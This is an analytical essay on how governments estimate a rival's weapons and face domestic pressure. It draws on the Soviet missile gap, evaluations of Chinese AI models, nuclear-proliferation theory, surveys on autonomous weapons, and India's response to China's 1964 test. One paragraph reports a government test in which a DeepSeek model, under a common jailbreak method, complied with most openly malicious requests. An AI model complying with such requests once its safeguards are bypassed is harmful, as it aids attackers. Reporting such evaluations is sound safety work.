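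Eisenhower also remembered an earlier false alarm. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying past. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, and the agencies later forecast a fleet of 500. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs of the bombers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was evidently building the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the forecast was about twice as high as it should have been.

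The agencies dropped their bomber forecast just as the missile forecast appeared. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter included in Bird and Bird, argues that analysts essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500 without solid evidence. In 1958 Eisenhower had an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, find out what had happened to the predicted bombers. Goodpaster's findings made the president more confident in resisting claims of a missile gap.

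Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, advised Eisenhower to tell the public that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from a great height. Eisenhower refused because he did not want to endanger the flights. Disclosure might have quietened some critics, but it would have meant admitting violations of Soviet airspace, and an honest statement would have had to mention the large areas that nobody had photographed. He was also guarded about satellites, and said at the October press conference that spying from orbit was a long way off, although the Air Force was already working on a reconnaissance satellite.

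This secrecy misled analysts as well as campaigning politicians. Kaplan found that nobody in the Senate knew about the U-2 flights or how widely the agencies disagreed, and that most Democrats heard only the Air Force's estimates. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions by assuming attacks with as few as 150 Soviet missiles. They thought this number was cautiously low because they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

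### The forecasts and the count

The agencies set out their joint forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, with dissents in the footnotes. The table compares three of these forecasts with the number of ICBM launchers that analysts later determined the Soviet Union had. Most of the figures come from an essay by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts, in Bird and Bird. The September 1961 figures are from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

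| Forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| June 1961, most agencies | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 (in September) | none given | 75–125 |
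| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Later count** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, every agency in early 1960 thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have more than 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. They were right, but even the lowest figure in the agreed range, 140, was 35 times the actual number.

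The main American mistake was to assume that because the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, it would deploy the missile in large numbers. The SS-6 flew well, but its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and it needed enormous support facilities. Soviet leaders put it on only four launchers and waited for a smaller successor. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but forecast the ICBM programme more accurately, which suggests that American assumptions were at fault as well as the lack of evidence.

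Some of the evidence had correctly suggested that the forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too high. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier of Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Dulles that the true number was much higher. An interagency committee found no evidence for his claim and suspected that his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles. Convair itself estimated that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service, so six were too few to support a forecast of 100 Soviet ICBMs within a year or two.

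Testing stayed slow. In late 1958 a panel of outside experts expected the total number of tests to reach 30 or 40 by the following July. By August 1959 it was only 25, and the panel concluded there was no crash programme. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large deployment might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of them. CIA analysts took this absence of evidence seriously, but the Air Force thought everyone had been looking in the wrong places.

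The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate of the Soviet force, because it would support the case for more American bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they stood to gain from a low one. Other agencies therefore discounted the Army and Navy's low forecasts, which turned out to be the closest. An agency's motive was a reason to check its forecast, but it did not show whether the forecast was right.

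The numbers also mattered less than the argument over them suggested. In August 1960 the CIA favoured a forecast of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Air Force favoured one of 700. According to that year's State Department *National Intelligence Estimate*, a programme of either size would have threatened SAC's bases from the beginning of 1961. Only the Army and Navy's forecast of 200 implied that the bombers were reasonably safe.

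Correcting the forecast also caused trouble. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, denied that there was a missile gap, explaining that analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Johnson promptly held a hearing to ask "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles replied that new evidence had given analysts a better grasp of Soviet plans, but he could not describe much of that evidence, and the senators remained sceptical.

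Better evidence soon arrived. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his American and British handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing about ICBMs. By September 1961 satellites had photographed enough of the likely sites for the agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to 10 to 25.

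The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. This was a large missile force, but it could not reach the United States, so West German and American officials should have drawn different conclusions from the same photographs.

### What Eisenhower refused and what he granted

Eisenhower refused most of the Gaither programme, including the 600 ICBMs and the national shelter system. He feared that permanent emergency spending would turn the country into a "garrison state" and damage the way of life it was supposed to protect.

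Eisenhower did agree to increase the defence budget. According to TIME's *Shapes Beneath the Wraps*, the administration prepared to ask for an extra $1.3 billion for fiscal 1958 and a budget of $40 billion for fiscal 1959. *Eisenhower for Our Time* puts the increase that resulted from Sputnik, the Gaither report and claims of a missile gap at about $2 billion. He had told his defence secretary and science adviser that he did not want to spend money in response to public pressure, so the increase was a real concession, though well short of what the Gaither panel wanted.

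President Eisenhower made other concessions that cost little. He appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. He also gave one Pentagon official authority over all missile development, to stop the armed services duplicating each other's work.

Creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) was a larger change. In February 1958 Eisenhower still preferred to leave space to the Pentagon and said he did not think the country had "an enemy on the moon". Killian persuaded him that a civilian agency would be better, and rival bills in Congress could have taken the decision away from him. He signed the law creating NASA that July, after accepting a Space Council that Johnson wanted and he did not. The agency received about $330 million for its first fiscal year.

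The administration proposed a four-year, $1.6 billion education programme to train teachers and support students, mainly in science and mathematics. Officials had begun planning it before Sputnik, so it was only partly a response to the launch. Congress replaced the proposed 10,000 scholarships a year with loans, which suited Eisenhower, and he signed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958.

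### Did he hold his policy or lose the argument?

The budget is the best evidence that Eisenhower held to his policy. He requested $41 billion for defence in fiscal 1961, only $1 billion more than he had sought two years earlier. Time reported that he shifted money within that total towards missiles, which received $6 billion in new funds, compared with $5.2 billion for aircraft. He also continued work on the missiles that the United States would need if the forecasts of a missile gap proved right. According to a later count, the United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

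The case that Eisenhower lost the argument rests on the 1960 election, in which John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap against Eisenhower's vice-president, Richard Nixon, and won. Gwertzman thought the Gaither report had helped spread belief in a gap by then. But Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 of a percentage point, and the campaign was also about a recession and his Catholicism. In a contest that close, the missile gap may have decided the result, but so may several other issues.

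Kennedy's build-up is more telling. According to Military Wiki, a user-written site, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, examined satellite photographs himself and stated in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In March, Kennedy still asked Congress for 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of the planned 19, and for money to double the capacity to build Minuteman missiles. The increase was not reversed after the September estimate, and the administration eventually settled on 1,000 Minutemen.

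Kennedy had other reasons for the build-up, including the Berlin crisis that summer and a desire for a force that could survive a first strike. The Polaris and Minuteman programmes had also begun under Eisenhower. Still, Eisenhower's limits on spending lasted only while he was in office. He never persuaded Congress that they were justified, and Kennedy had promised to spend more before he had seen the best evidence.

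The public learned of the correction in the autumn of 1961. A newspaper columnist published the gist of the September estimate within days. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces could strike back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He could make the comparison without explaining how the government knew, and Eisenhower might have done the same if his evidence had been as strong.

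### Testing Chinese AI models

Assessors can obtain and test many Chinese AI models, which nobody could do with Soviet missiles, because many Chinese developers publish their models' files, or weights. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose release that January had alarmed American politicians. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best.

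CAISI also found that when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That is a good reason for a bank to avoid DeepSeek, but it should not reassure the invented minister, because a government that wants to attack a power grid would prefer a model that complies with such requests.

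Analysts often express the gap between American and Chinese models in months, counted from the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. A Chinese model released in April that matches the best American score of the previous August is eight months behind. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. That spring, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

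In a December 2025 trends report, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap between models with published weights and models with private weights at roughly four to eight months. Many of the strongest models with published weights are Chinese, so the figure is a rough guide to China's position, but it also covers American and European models.

These estimates are much closer together than the missile forecasts of 1960. They are not fully independent, though, because evaluators often use the same or similar benchmarks. If Chinese developers train their models on published test problems, every evaluator who relies on those problems will underestimate the lag.

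A lag in months is also easy to misread. Eight months can separate a system that fails at a task from one that does it reliably if models are improving quickly, but may hardly matter if they are improving slowly. The lag doesn't measure how long the country behind would need to catch up, since the leader keeps improving.

### What the tests miss

A benchmark score shows how a model performed when evaluators tested it. A military unit with more time could train the model further on attacks, connect it to better tools and let it try thousands of times. The score is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum of what the model could do, at least on problems it has not seen before.

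Tests also reveal little about whether a state can use the model at scale. By early 1960 CIA analysts had begun to count launchers as well as missiles, because a missile could not be fired without one. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing power to run many copies at once. To attack a power grid, the state would also need trained operators and a way into the network. A country with a slightly weaker model and far more chips might be the more dangerous rival.

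Evaluators can also have a stake in what they find. The Air Force gained if the Soviet threat looked large, and the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, gains if Chinese models look inferior. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to warn against relying on foreign AI. This does not make the results wrong, and outsiders can download the same models and repeat many of the tests, a check that senators in 1960 did not have.

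Outsiders cannot run such a check on an unreleased model. American firms already restrict access to some of their newest models, so comparisons of public models may understate the American lead. A Chinese company or ministry may also have a better model than any it has published. Analysts would then have to rely on indirect signs, such as chip purchases, electricity use, the movements of leading researchers and reports from human sources. If they found nothing, they would face the same problem as with the missing construction workers.

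The agencies handled that problem well in September 1961. They believed the Soviet Union might be able to fire ICBMs from only a few launchers, but set the top of their range at 25 to allow for sites they had not detected. The invented minister's staff could do the same by reporting how far the rival's known software trails their own country's, then giving a separate, wider range for what the rival may be keeping secret.

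## Working out who is pressing for a programme, and why

Suppose the invented minister's staff estimate a 30% chance that the rival can shut down a working, defended grid. The minister presents this estimate to the governing party's MPs, and the demands for a programme hardly change. Some supporters think the estimate is too low. Others would want a programme even if the chance were 5%, because it would bring them votes, money or interesting work. Better evidence may persuade those who doubt the estimate, but it will not satisfy a laboratory director who wants a larger budget.

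### Sagan's domestic-politics model

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) describes a domestic-politics model, in which a weapon serves the interests of particular people inside the state, whether or not it makes the country safer. This is one of Sagan's alternatives to the usual explanation, which he called dangerously inadequate, that a state builds nuclear weapons when a rival threatens it and no ally offers reliable protection.

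Sagan found that three groups often appear in the histories of nuclear programmes: officials and scientists in the state's nuclear establishment, officers in parts of the armed forces, and politicians whose party or voters want the bomb. The idea for a weapon often starts in a state laboratory, where scientists find it technically exciting and expect it to bring in money and prestige. They then find or create a sponsor in the armed forces. Together, the scientists and officers win over ministers and legislators by shaping their beliefs about the threat, the cost and the benefits. Sagan calls such programmes "solutions looking for a problem", and a rival's test gives their supporters a threat they can use to justify the weapon.

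Realists, who explain state behaviour mainly by threats from other states, accept that agencies have their own interests. They think these interests settle details, such as whether a country builds 500 or 1,000 missiles, and that a consensus to match a nuclear rival will form quickly whatever the agencies want. Farago (2025) reviewed several nuclear decisions in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* and concluded that domestic politics matters but is influenced by security concerns. On that view, a politician can gain votes by demanding a bomb only because voters already feel threatened.

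Sagan concedes that nobody has a good theory of when such coalitions form and win. But he points out that scholars testing the security explanation often start from a decision to build and look back for the threat that "must" have caused it. An analyst who suspects self-interest can make the same mistake, since almost any weapon benefits somebody. It is safer to ask what would make a group drop its demand. People worried about the rival should want less if the threat shrinks, and should accept other protection if it works.

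### What each group wants

An opposition party gains if voters think the government is weak, and it does not have to pay for the programme or run it. It usually demands something large and simple, such as a funded programme with a start date. The best sign of its motive is how it responds to a concession. If the government doubles spending on grid defence and the opposition immediately calls for triple, it is probably competing to look tough. The minister can also offer its leaders a confidential briefing. A refusal would be suspicious but not conclusive, because leaders who accept cannot discuss in public what they learn. A party with something to gain may also be sincere, as the Senate Democrats who talked about a missile gap may have been, since most of them had seen only the Air Force's estimates.

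MPs in the governing party have more to lose, because they may lose their own seats if the government falls. They tend to ask for a review, a free vote or a small programme with a reassuring name. In the invented case, a third of them signed the opposition's motion, and their names should help to explain why. Those with narrow majorities are probably afraid of the next election, so a popular substitute might satisfy them. Those who have opposed the minister on unrelated matters may want a new minister, and a policy on power grids will not change that. A few may have argued for the capability long before the rival's demonstration, and the minister will have to answer them on the merits.

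Agencies and laboratories that would run the programme stand to gain staff, money and a more important mission. Their demands are much more specific than a politician's, such as a named system, 40 posts or a line in next year's budget. An old proposal with a new introduction is a sign that the demand existed before the rival's demonstration, as when a laboratory asked for the same 40 posts two years ago to meet a different threat. The proposal may still be a good one. The American education programme of 1958 was also planned before Sputnik, and it did not become a worse idea when officials used the launch to sell it.

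The minister should also not assume that a military command speaks for its soldiers. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) describes a survey in which military personnel, veterans and people with relatives in the military opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did, with active-duty troops the most opposed.

Firms want contracts and sometimes lighter regulation. They ask for guaranteed purchases, subsidised computing power or exemptions from safety rules, and present these as the way to catch up with the rival. A firm that mainly wants revenue should be as willing to sell software that protects grids as software that attacks them, if the contracts are worth the same. If a firm mainly wants exemptions, it will keep asking for them whatever the government buys. Some firms press for restrictions instead. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr,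 Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions the public dispute in which Anthropic tried to restrict military uses of its AI and the Pentagon objected.

Newspapers need readers and sources. A darkened replica of a city makes a better front page than a probability of 30%, and an official who leaks an alarming estimate may leak again if the paper prints it prominently. Editors more often demand an explanation or a resignation than a particular weapon, and they lose interest when something else happens. The minister's staff should trace the figure in the headline to its origin. If six newspapers report that the country is "three years behind" and all got this from the same colonel, the minister has only one claim to check. The colonel may also be part of an agency's campaign.

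Voters mostly want protection from blackouts at a price they can accept. Few could describe the system they want the government to build, so they are the group most likely to accept a substitute. They may also not be pressing very hard. In India after China's 1964 nuclear test, the demand for a bomb came mainly from elites.

These groups overlap. Senator Symington, who attacked Eisenhower after Sputnik, had been Air Force secretary. A retired general may advise a missile firm, write a newspaper column and sincerely fear the rival. It is more important to work out what would satisfy the general than to assign the general to a group.

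### Exaggerated threats and honest mistakes

Political scientists use the term *threat inflation* for attempts to make a danger look larger or more urgent than the evidence justifies. In 2004, Chaim Kaufmann argued that before the Iraq war the Bush administration had convinced the American public of a nuclear threat that the available evidence did not support. The administration controlled which intelligence became public, and the press, the opposition and outside experts did too little to correct it. Kaufmann's argument fits Sagan's point that a coalition can win by controlling information, without having the most votes.

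The problem with the concept is that it depends on someone knowing the true size of the threat. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than Western agencies had believed, so anyone who had sounded alarmist in 1990 would have been partly right. A realist would add that planning for something worse than the most likely case can be sensible, because underestimating an enemy may do more harm than overestimating one.

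It is therefore fairer to compare public claims with what the people making them had good reason to believe at the time than with what later turned out to be true. Most of the analysts who forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles seem to have believed their forecasts, so they were not inflating the threat in Kaufmann's sense. If the colonel who told journalists "three years" had written "one to three years, low confidence" in an internal report the same week, that would be threat inflation.

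### What a political penalty does to the decision

A small model shows how much difference domestic pressure can make. Let *c* be the cost of building the capability, and *L* the loss the country suffers if the rival has it and the country does not. Let *p* be the probability that the rival has it. Holding back then has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and the government builds if this is greater than *c*, which means that

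*p* > *c*/*L*.

Now suppose that the government also pays a political penalty *d*, in lost votes or authority, if it holds back. Holding back costs *p* × *L* + *d*, so the government builds if

*p* > (*c* − *d*)/*L*.

These numbers are illustrative. With *c* = 4 and *L* = 10, the government builds if it puts the chance that the rival has the capability above 40%. A penalty of *d* = 1.5 lowers this threshold to 25%. The minister's staff put the chance at 30%. Without the penalty, the expected loss is 3 from holding back and 4 from building, so the minister holds back. With the penalty, the expected loss from holding back rises to 4.5, so the minister builds even though the staff's estimate is still 30%.

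The penalty changes the government's decision only if the estimate lies between 25% and 40%. Above 40%, the government would build anyway, and below 25% it would hold back despite the pressure. If the penalty were as large as the cost of building, the threshold would be zero, and the government would build on almost any suspicion. If the government's own supporters would instead punish it for breaking its promise, so that *d* is −1, the threshold rises to 50%.

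The groups affect different parts of the model. The opposition mainly raises *d*. Agencies can raise *p* and *L* through their reports on the rival, and they or the firms can make *c* look smaller by bidding low. If an optimistic bid cuts the apparent cost from 4 to 3 and the penalty stays at 1.5, the threshold falls to 15%. This is a reason to have someone other than the laboratory estimate the price, and to keep the penalty out of the staff's report. The governing party suffers the penalty, while the country pays for the programme and bears the loss, so if the report adds them together, the minister will see which choice is convenient rather than which is safe.

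The model leaves out a good deal:

- Building may not work, or may only partly protect the country. If having the same tool prevents just half of the loss, the threshold without any penalty doubles to 80%. An ability to black out the rival's cities does not keep the lights on at home.
- The government has choices besides building and holding back. A hedge costs less than *c* and may remove part of *L*.
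- Waiting can improve the estimate of *p*, which is worth something if the programme would be hard to cancel.
- The rival reacts. The model treats *p* as a fact about the world, but a rival that was only staging demonstrations may start a real programme when it sees the country begin one. If that reaction costs the country another 2, the threshold without a penalty rises from 40% to 60%.

The rival's reaction is the most serious omission, because the rival also hears the domestic debate.

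### How a hawk at home can provoke both sides

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) is a mathematical study of how a third person with no power to decide anything can push two leaders into a conflict by speaking in public. Each leader chooses to be tough or restrained without knowing how much the other loses by being tough. They might be deciding whether to build a weapon, send troops or bargain aggressively. In the table, *k* is a leader's loss from being tough, *G* is the gain from being tough while the other side is restrained, and *E* is the loss from being restrained while the other side is tough.

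| Payoff to our leader | Rival is tough | Rival is restrained |
|---|---|---|
| **We are tough** | −*k* | *G* − *k* |
| **We are restrained** | −*E* | 0 |

If *q* is the probability that the rival will be tough, our leader does better by being tough when

*G* − *k* + (*E* − *G*) × *q* > 0.

Suppose a leader loses 6 points by being soft when the rival is tough, gains 3 by being tough when the rival is soft, and gives up 4 by being tough in either case. This leader will be tough if the chance that the rival is tough exceeds one in three, so fear of the rival makes the leader tougher. Economists call the two sides' actions *strategic complements* in this situation, because more of one leads to more of the other. If the loss is instead 3 and the gain 6, the same leader will be tough only if the chance that the rival is tough is below two in three. A threatening rival now makes the leader back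 down, and the actions are *strategic substitutes*.

Baliga and Sjöström add an "extremist" to this game, who knows the mind of one of the leaders. This could be a former defence minister who still dines with the cabinet and wants the country to build the grid weapon whatever the rival does. Everyone, including the rival, knows this, yet a speech by the former minister can still affect people.

A hawk's belligerent speech works because the hawk gives it only when the minister is wavering. The hawk would still like the rival to be restrained, and the speech makes the rival tougher, so the hawk has no reason to give it if the minister is certain to build or certain to refuse. The rival therefore learns from the speech that the minister is wavering, and expects the minister to give in and build. It becomes tough in response, unless it would be restrained against anyone. The minister foresees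 this and builds out of fear. Each side is tough because it correctly expects the other to be, though both might have held back without the hawk.

Even the hawk's silence does harm. If the hawk says nothing, the rival infers that the minister is not wavering, and so must be either firmly for the weapon or firmly against it. This rules out many of the ministers who would have stayed restrained if unprovoked, so the rival becomes somewhat more suspicious than it would be if there were no hawk. In the model, both leaders end up worse off whatever the hawk does, even if they favour toughness themselves, since they too would rather face a restrained opponent.

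The result depends on strategic complements, meaning that a side loses more by being caught out than it would gain by being the only tough side. With substitutes, a hawk cannot influence the leaders, because a speech that made the rival tougher would make the hawk's own country back down. Someone who wants peace above all else still can. A peace rally may lead the government at home to hold back, but it also encourages the other side to be aggressive.

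Public opinion in the rival country can make matters worse. Baliga and Sjöström add a reward for a leader who responds toughly to a provocation, and mention that Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 election partly because he had failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis. If the reward is greater than the difference between *E* and *G*, which is 3 in the first example, and some technical conditions hold, the two leaders cannot agree to ignore the speech, because both would know that the rival's leader has too much to gain at home from answering it. An official judging whether a speech is dangerous should therefore study the rival's domestic politics as well as the speaker's motives.

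How far this applies to the invented minister is uncertain. The leaders in the model choose simultaneously, while the minister's rival has already staged a demonstration. If the rival has irrevocably decided to field its weapon, no speech can make its choice worse. The model fits better if the rival has only a prototype and is still deciding whether to build more. The hawk must also know what the minister thinks, because a hawk who is guessing may provoke the rival without persuading the minister.

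It is also not always clear whether actions are complements or substitutes. Americans disagreed throughout the Cold War about whether firmness would make the Soviet Union retreat or arm faster. The result still holds with a little uncertainty about this, but not with a lot. For the grid weapon, the staff could compare what the country would lose if only the rival had it with what the country would gain if it alone had the weapon. If the loss is clearly larger, the minister has a reason to brief potential hawks privately and ask them to raise their concerns in closed session.

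### Do voters want to match a rival?

In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz published experiments on whether Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depends on how the question is put. He asked one group without giving any background. Others first read that foreign countries or armed groups were developing such weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. The question was otherwise the same, so any difference between the groups' answers should reflect what they had read.

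In the group given no background, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher when Horowitz presented the weapons as more necessary, including when he told people that others were developing them. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, in The Colgate Maroon-News, quotes a later lecture in which he put this strongly, saying that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries already have the technology.

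Charli Carpenter, who had run the 2013 survey, objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Horowitz had used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than a representative cross-section. More importantly, his scenarios contained only arguments in favour of the weapons and did not mention that they might malfunction, kill civilians or make war more likely. Carpenter compared this with polls on drone strikes whose questions assume the strikes are legal and effective. Support falls when pollsters remove these assumptions, and falls further when they mention civilian deaths.

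She also pointed out that 50% of respondents remained opposed after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people's qualms simply go away. But the 50% can't be compared directly with the 48%, because Horowitz ran separate experiments on developing the weapons and on using them.

Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had wanted to test how firm the opposition was, and that presenting arguments for the weapons was the right way to do so. Some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He agreed that it would be worth testing scenarios in which they were less effective. His sample had produced a baseline similar to Carpenter's, which gives some reason to trust it. He argued that most people know little about autonomous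 weapons, so their opinions will depend on how politicians and campaigners describe them.

Carpenter and Horowitz were both right, but about different questions. Carpenter's method is better for finding out what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them. Horowitz's is closer to what happens after a rival's demonstration, when newspapers and politicians tell the public that others have the weapon. But his respondents never heard a reply from the government, which the public could hear in a real debate.

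Later surveys support his main finding. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents read that rivals were already developing them, and also when they read that allies were. The effect of allies' programmes suggests that fear of an enemy is not the only cause. Some people may simply take other countries' programmes as a sign that the weapons are normal or inevitable. A minister facing such opinion might do better to name respected countries that have chosen not to build the weapons than to dispute how dangerous the rival is.

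Gallup asked a similar question in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that promotes the country's competitiveness in AI. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, almost the same as Horowitz's baseline nine years earlier. Opinion changed when the pollsters asked about a scenario in which another country was developing such weapons.

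Other recent research suggests the effect has limits. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which Peace Research Center Prague summarises in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* They varied the risk that a weapon would hit the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk affected people in much the same way in all four countries, while the enemy's identity made no significant difference. The experiment was about using a weapon, not matching a rival's programme, but it suggests that people pay attention to whether a weapon works safely. This gives the minister an argument that Horowitz's respondents never read.

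Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country. In the United States, a 2026 poll for ITIF, a technology think tank, found that 53% were very concerned about other nations using AI militarily against the country, but only 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Many people evidently fear a rival's military use of AI without wanting their own country to build AI-controlled weapons.

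Jungherr and colleagues also looked at who supports military AI. People who expected AI to benefit society were the most favourable, and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more favourable than others. To the researchers' surprise, those who saw greater risks in AI tended to be more supportive too. They suggest that some people may regard a dangerous technology as one their country needs to have. The survey shows only a correlation, but if a minister defends the limit by describing how dangerous AI is, some listeners may conclude that the country should build it first.

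Whether people change their opinions may depend on why they hold them. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) distinguishes moral conviction about the nature of autonomous weapons from concern about their results. A rival's successful demonstration could easily change the mind of someone who opposes the weapons because they might not work, but it gives no reason to reconsider to someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill.

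All these surveys ask whether a country should develop or use a weapon, but not whether a government should break a promise not to build one. This matters to the minister because some voters may dislike a broken promise more than they like the weapon. The surveys also count people who mildly prefer a programme the same as people who will change their vote over it, though only the second group adds much to the political penalty.

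The minister could commission a better test at home. Four groups of people would read about the government's promise. The first would read nothing else, the second would also read about the rival's demonstration, the third about the demonstration and an ally's guarantee, and the fourth about the demonstration and the risk that the weapon might spread to the country's own grid. Everyone would then say whether the government should keep the promise and whether its decision would affect their vote. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two groups, the pollsters would need about 1,600 people in each, or 6,400 in all. A poll of that size is expensive, but it would cost far less than a weapons programme.

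## Holding a governing party and a parliament: India after China's 1964 test

In the hypothetical case, a third of the governing party's MPs have signed the motion against the minister. India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, faced a larger revolt in the autumn of 1964. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October, four months after he took office, and most speakers at his party's next national meeting wanted India to build one too. Shastri won the argument that autumn, and India began no weapons programme. But he relaxed the limit to keep it in place, and his successor exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

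### The limit Shastri inherited

Jawaharlal Nehru, who led India from independence in 1947 until his death in May 1964, had promised that the country would use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. This policy had no legal force, and Nehru knew that it could change. Chakma's *Toward Pokhran II* (2005) reports that he once noted in the margin of a memo that the civil programme had a built-in advantage for defence if the need arose. The Australian high commissioner, James Plimsoll, reported in *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs* (1964) that R.K. Nehru, a senior Indian diplomat, had told him that the late prime minister had never permanently ruled out nuclear weapons, and had approved a plutonium plant knowing that its main value was military.

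That plant opened in June 1964, next to a Canadian-built reactor that had been producing plutonium since October 1963. Mukherjee and Sagar (2018), in *Pragmatism in Indian strategic thought*, calculate that India would have had enough plutonium for one explosion by mid-1965.

The Jana Sangh, a Hindu nationalist party, had demanded nuclear weapons since India lost a short border war to China in 1962. At the last election, it had won only 14 of the 494 seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, while Shastri's Congress party had won 361. No opposition motion could pass without support from Congress members. A week before the test, the journalist Inder Malhotra predicted in *The Statesman* that pressure for a new policy would come from inside Congress as well as from the opposition.

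### Bhabha's figures and the party meeting

Three days after the test, Shastri said on the radio that India's policy would not change. Homi Bhabha, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, then made that policy much harder to defend. In a broadcast on 24 October, he said that 50 atomic bombs would cost under 100 million rupees ($21 million). According to Plimsoll's report of 2 November, Bhabha also said that India could make a bomb within 18 months, and that a ten-kiloton explosion would cost 1.75 million rupees (about $370,000) and a two-megaton explosion 3 million. If Bhabha was right, the government could no longer say that India was unable to build a bomb, and had to explain why it would not.

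In private, Bhabha was more cautious. He had told Nehru before the test that a Chinese explosion would have no military significance, and that even a few Chinese bombs would make little difference, according to the Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves*, a summary of papers from Indian archives. But he took the psychological effect seriously, and wanted India to be able to show that it could match a Chinese test within a few months. He thought India would need a deterrent only if China began producing weapons regularly. His public claim of 18 months fits this view, since it advertised India's capability without committing it to do anything. Most of his listeners, however, took it as an argument for building a bomb.

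Support for an Indian bomb rose quickly among the country's future commanders. The day after the test, the staff and students of the National Defence College spent half a day discussing whether India should make one, and 25% were in favour. When they repeated the discussion in the second week of November, 75% were in favour, according to figures the college's commandant, Vice Admiral Adhar Kumar Chatterji, gave Plimsoll. China had not tested again or revealed a missile in the meantime, so the change probably came from the debate at home, including Bhabha's cost figures. But the college was a small and unusual group, and Chatterji himself still thought a delivery system would be too costly and complicated.

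The All India Congress Committee, the party's national assembly, met on 7 November. Indian Express' *Shastri gets his way on nuclear policy* (2012) reports that the meeting, at Durgapur in West Bengal, surprised the leadership. More than 100 members had signed a petition for a closed session at which they could argue for "an independent nuclear deterrent". A cabinet minister, Mehr Chand Khanna, had already called publicly for a bomb without asking Shastri's permission. When a reporter asked why he had not corrected Khanna, Shastri replied that so many people were saying so many things that he could not correct them all. Disciplining Khanna might have turned a policy disagreement into a leadership contest.

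Most of the speakers, including a general secretary of the party, wanted the bomb. Shastri argued that India was already suffering from the cost of conventional rearmament and would have to abandon its development plans if it built the bomb. He also said that nuclear weapons were contrary to the teachings of Gandhi and Nehru, and that one or two bombs would never be enough because India would be drawn into competition with China.

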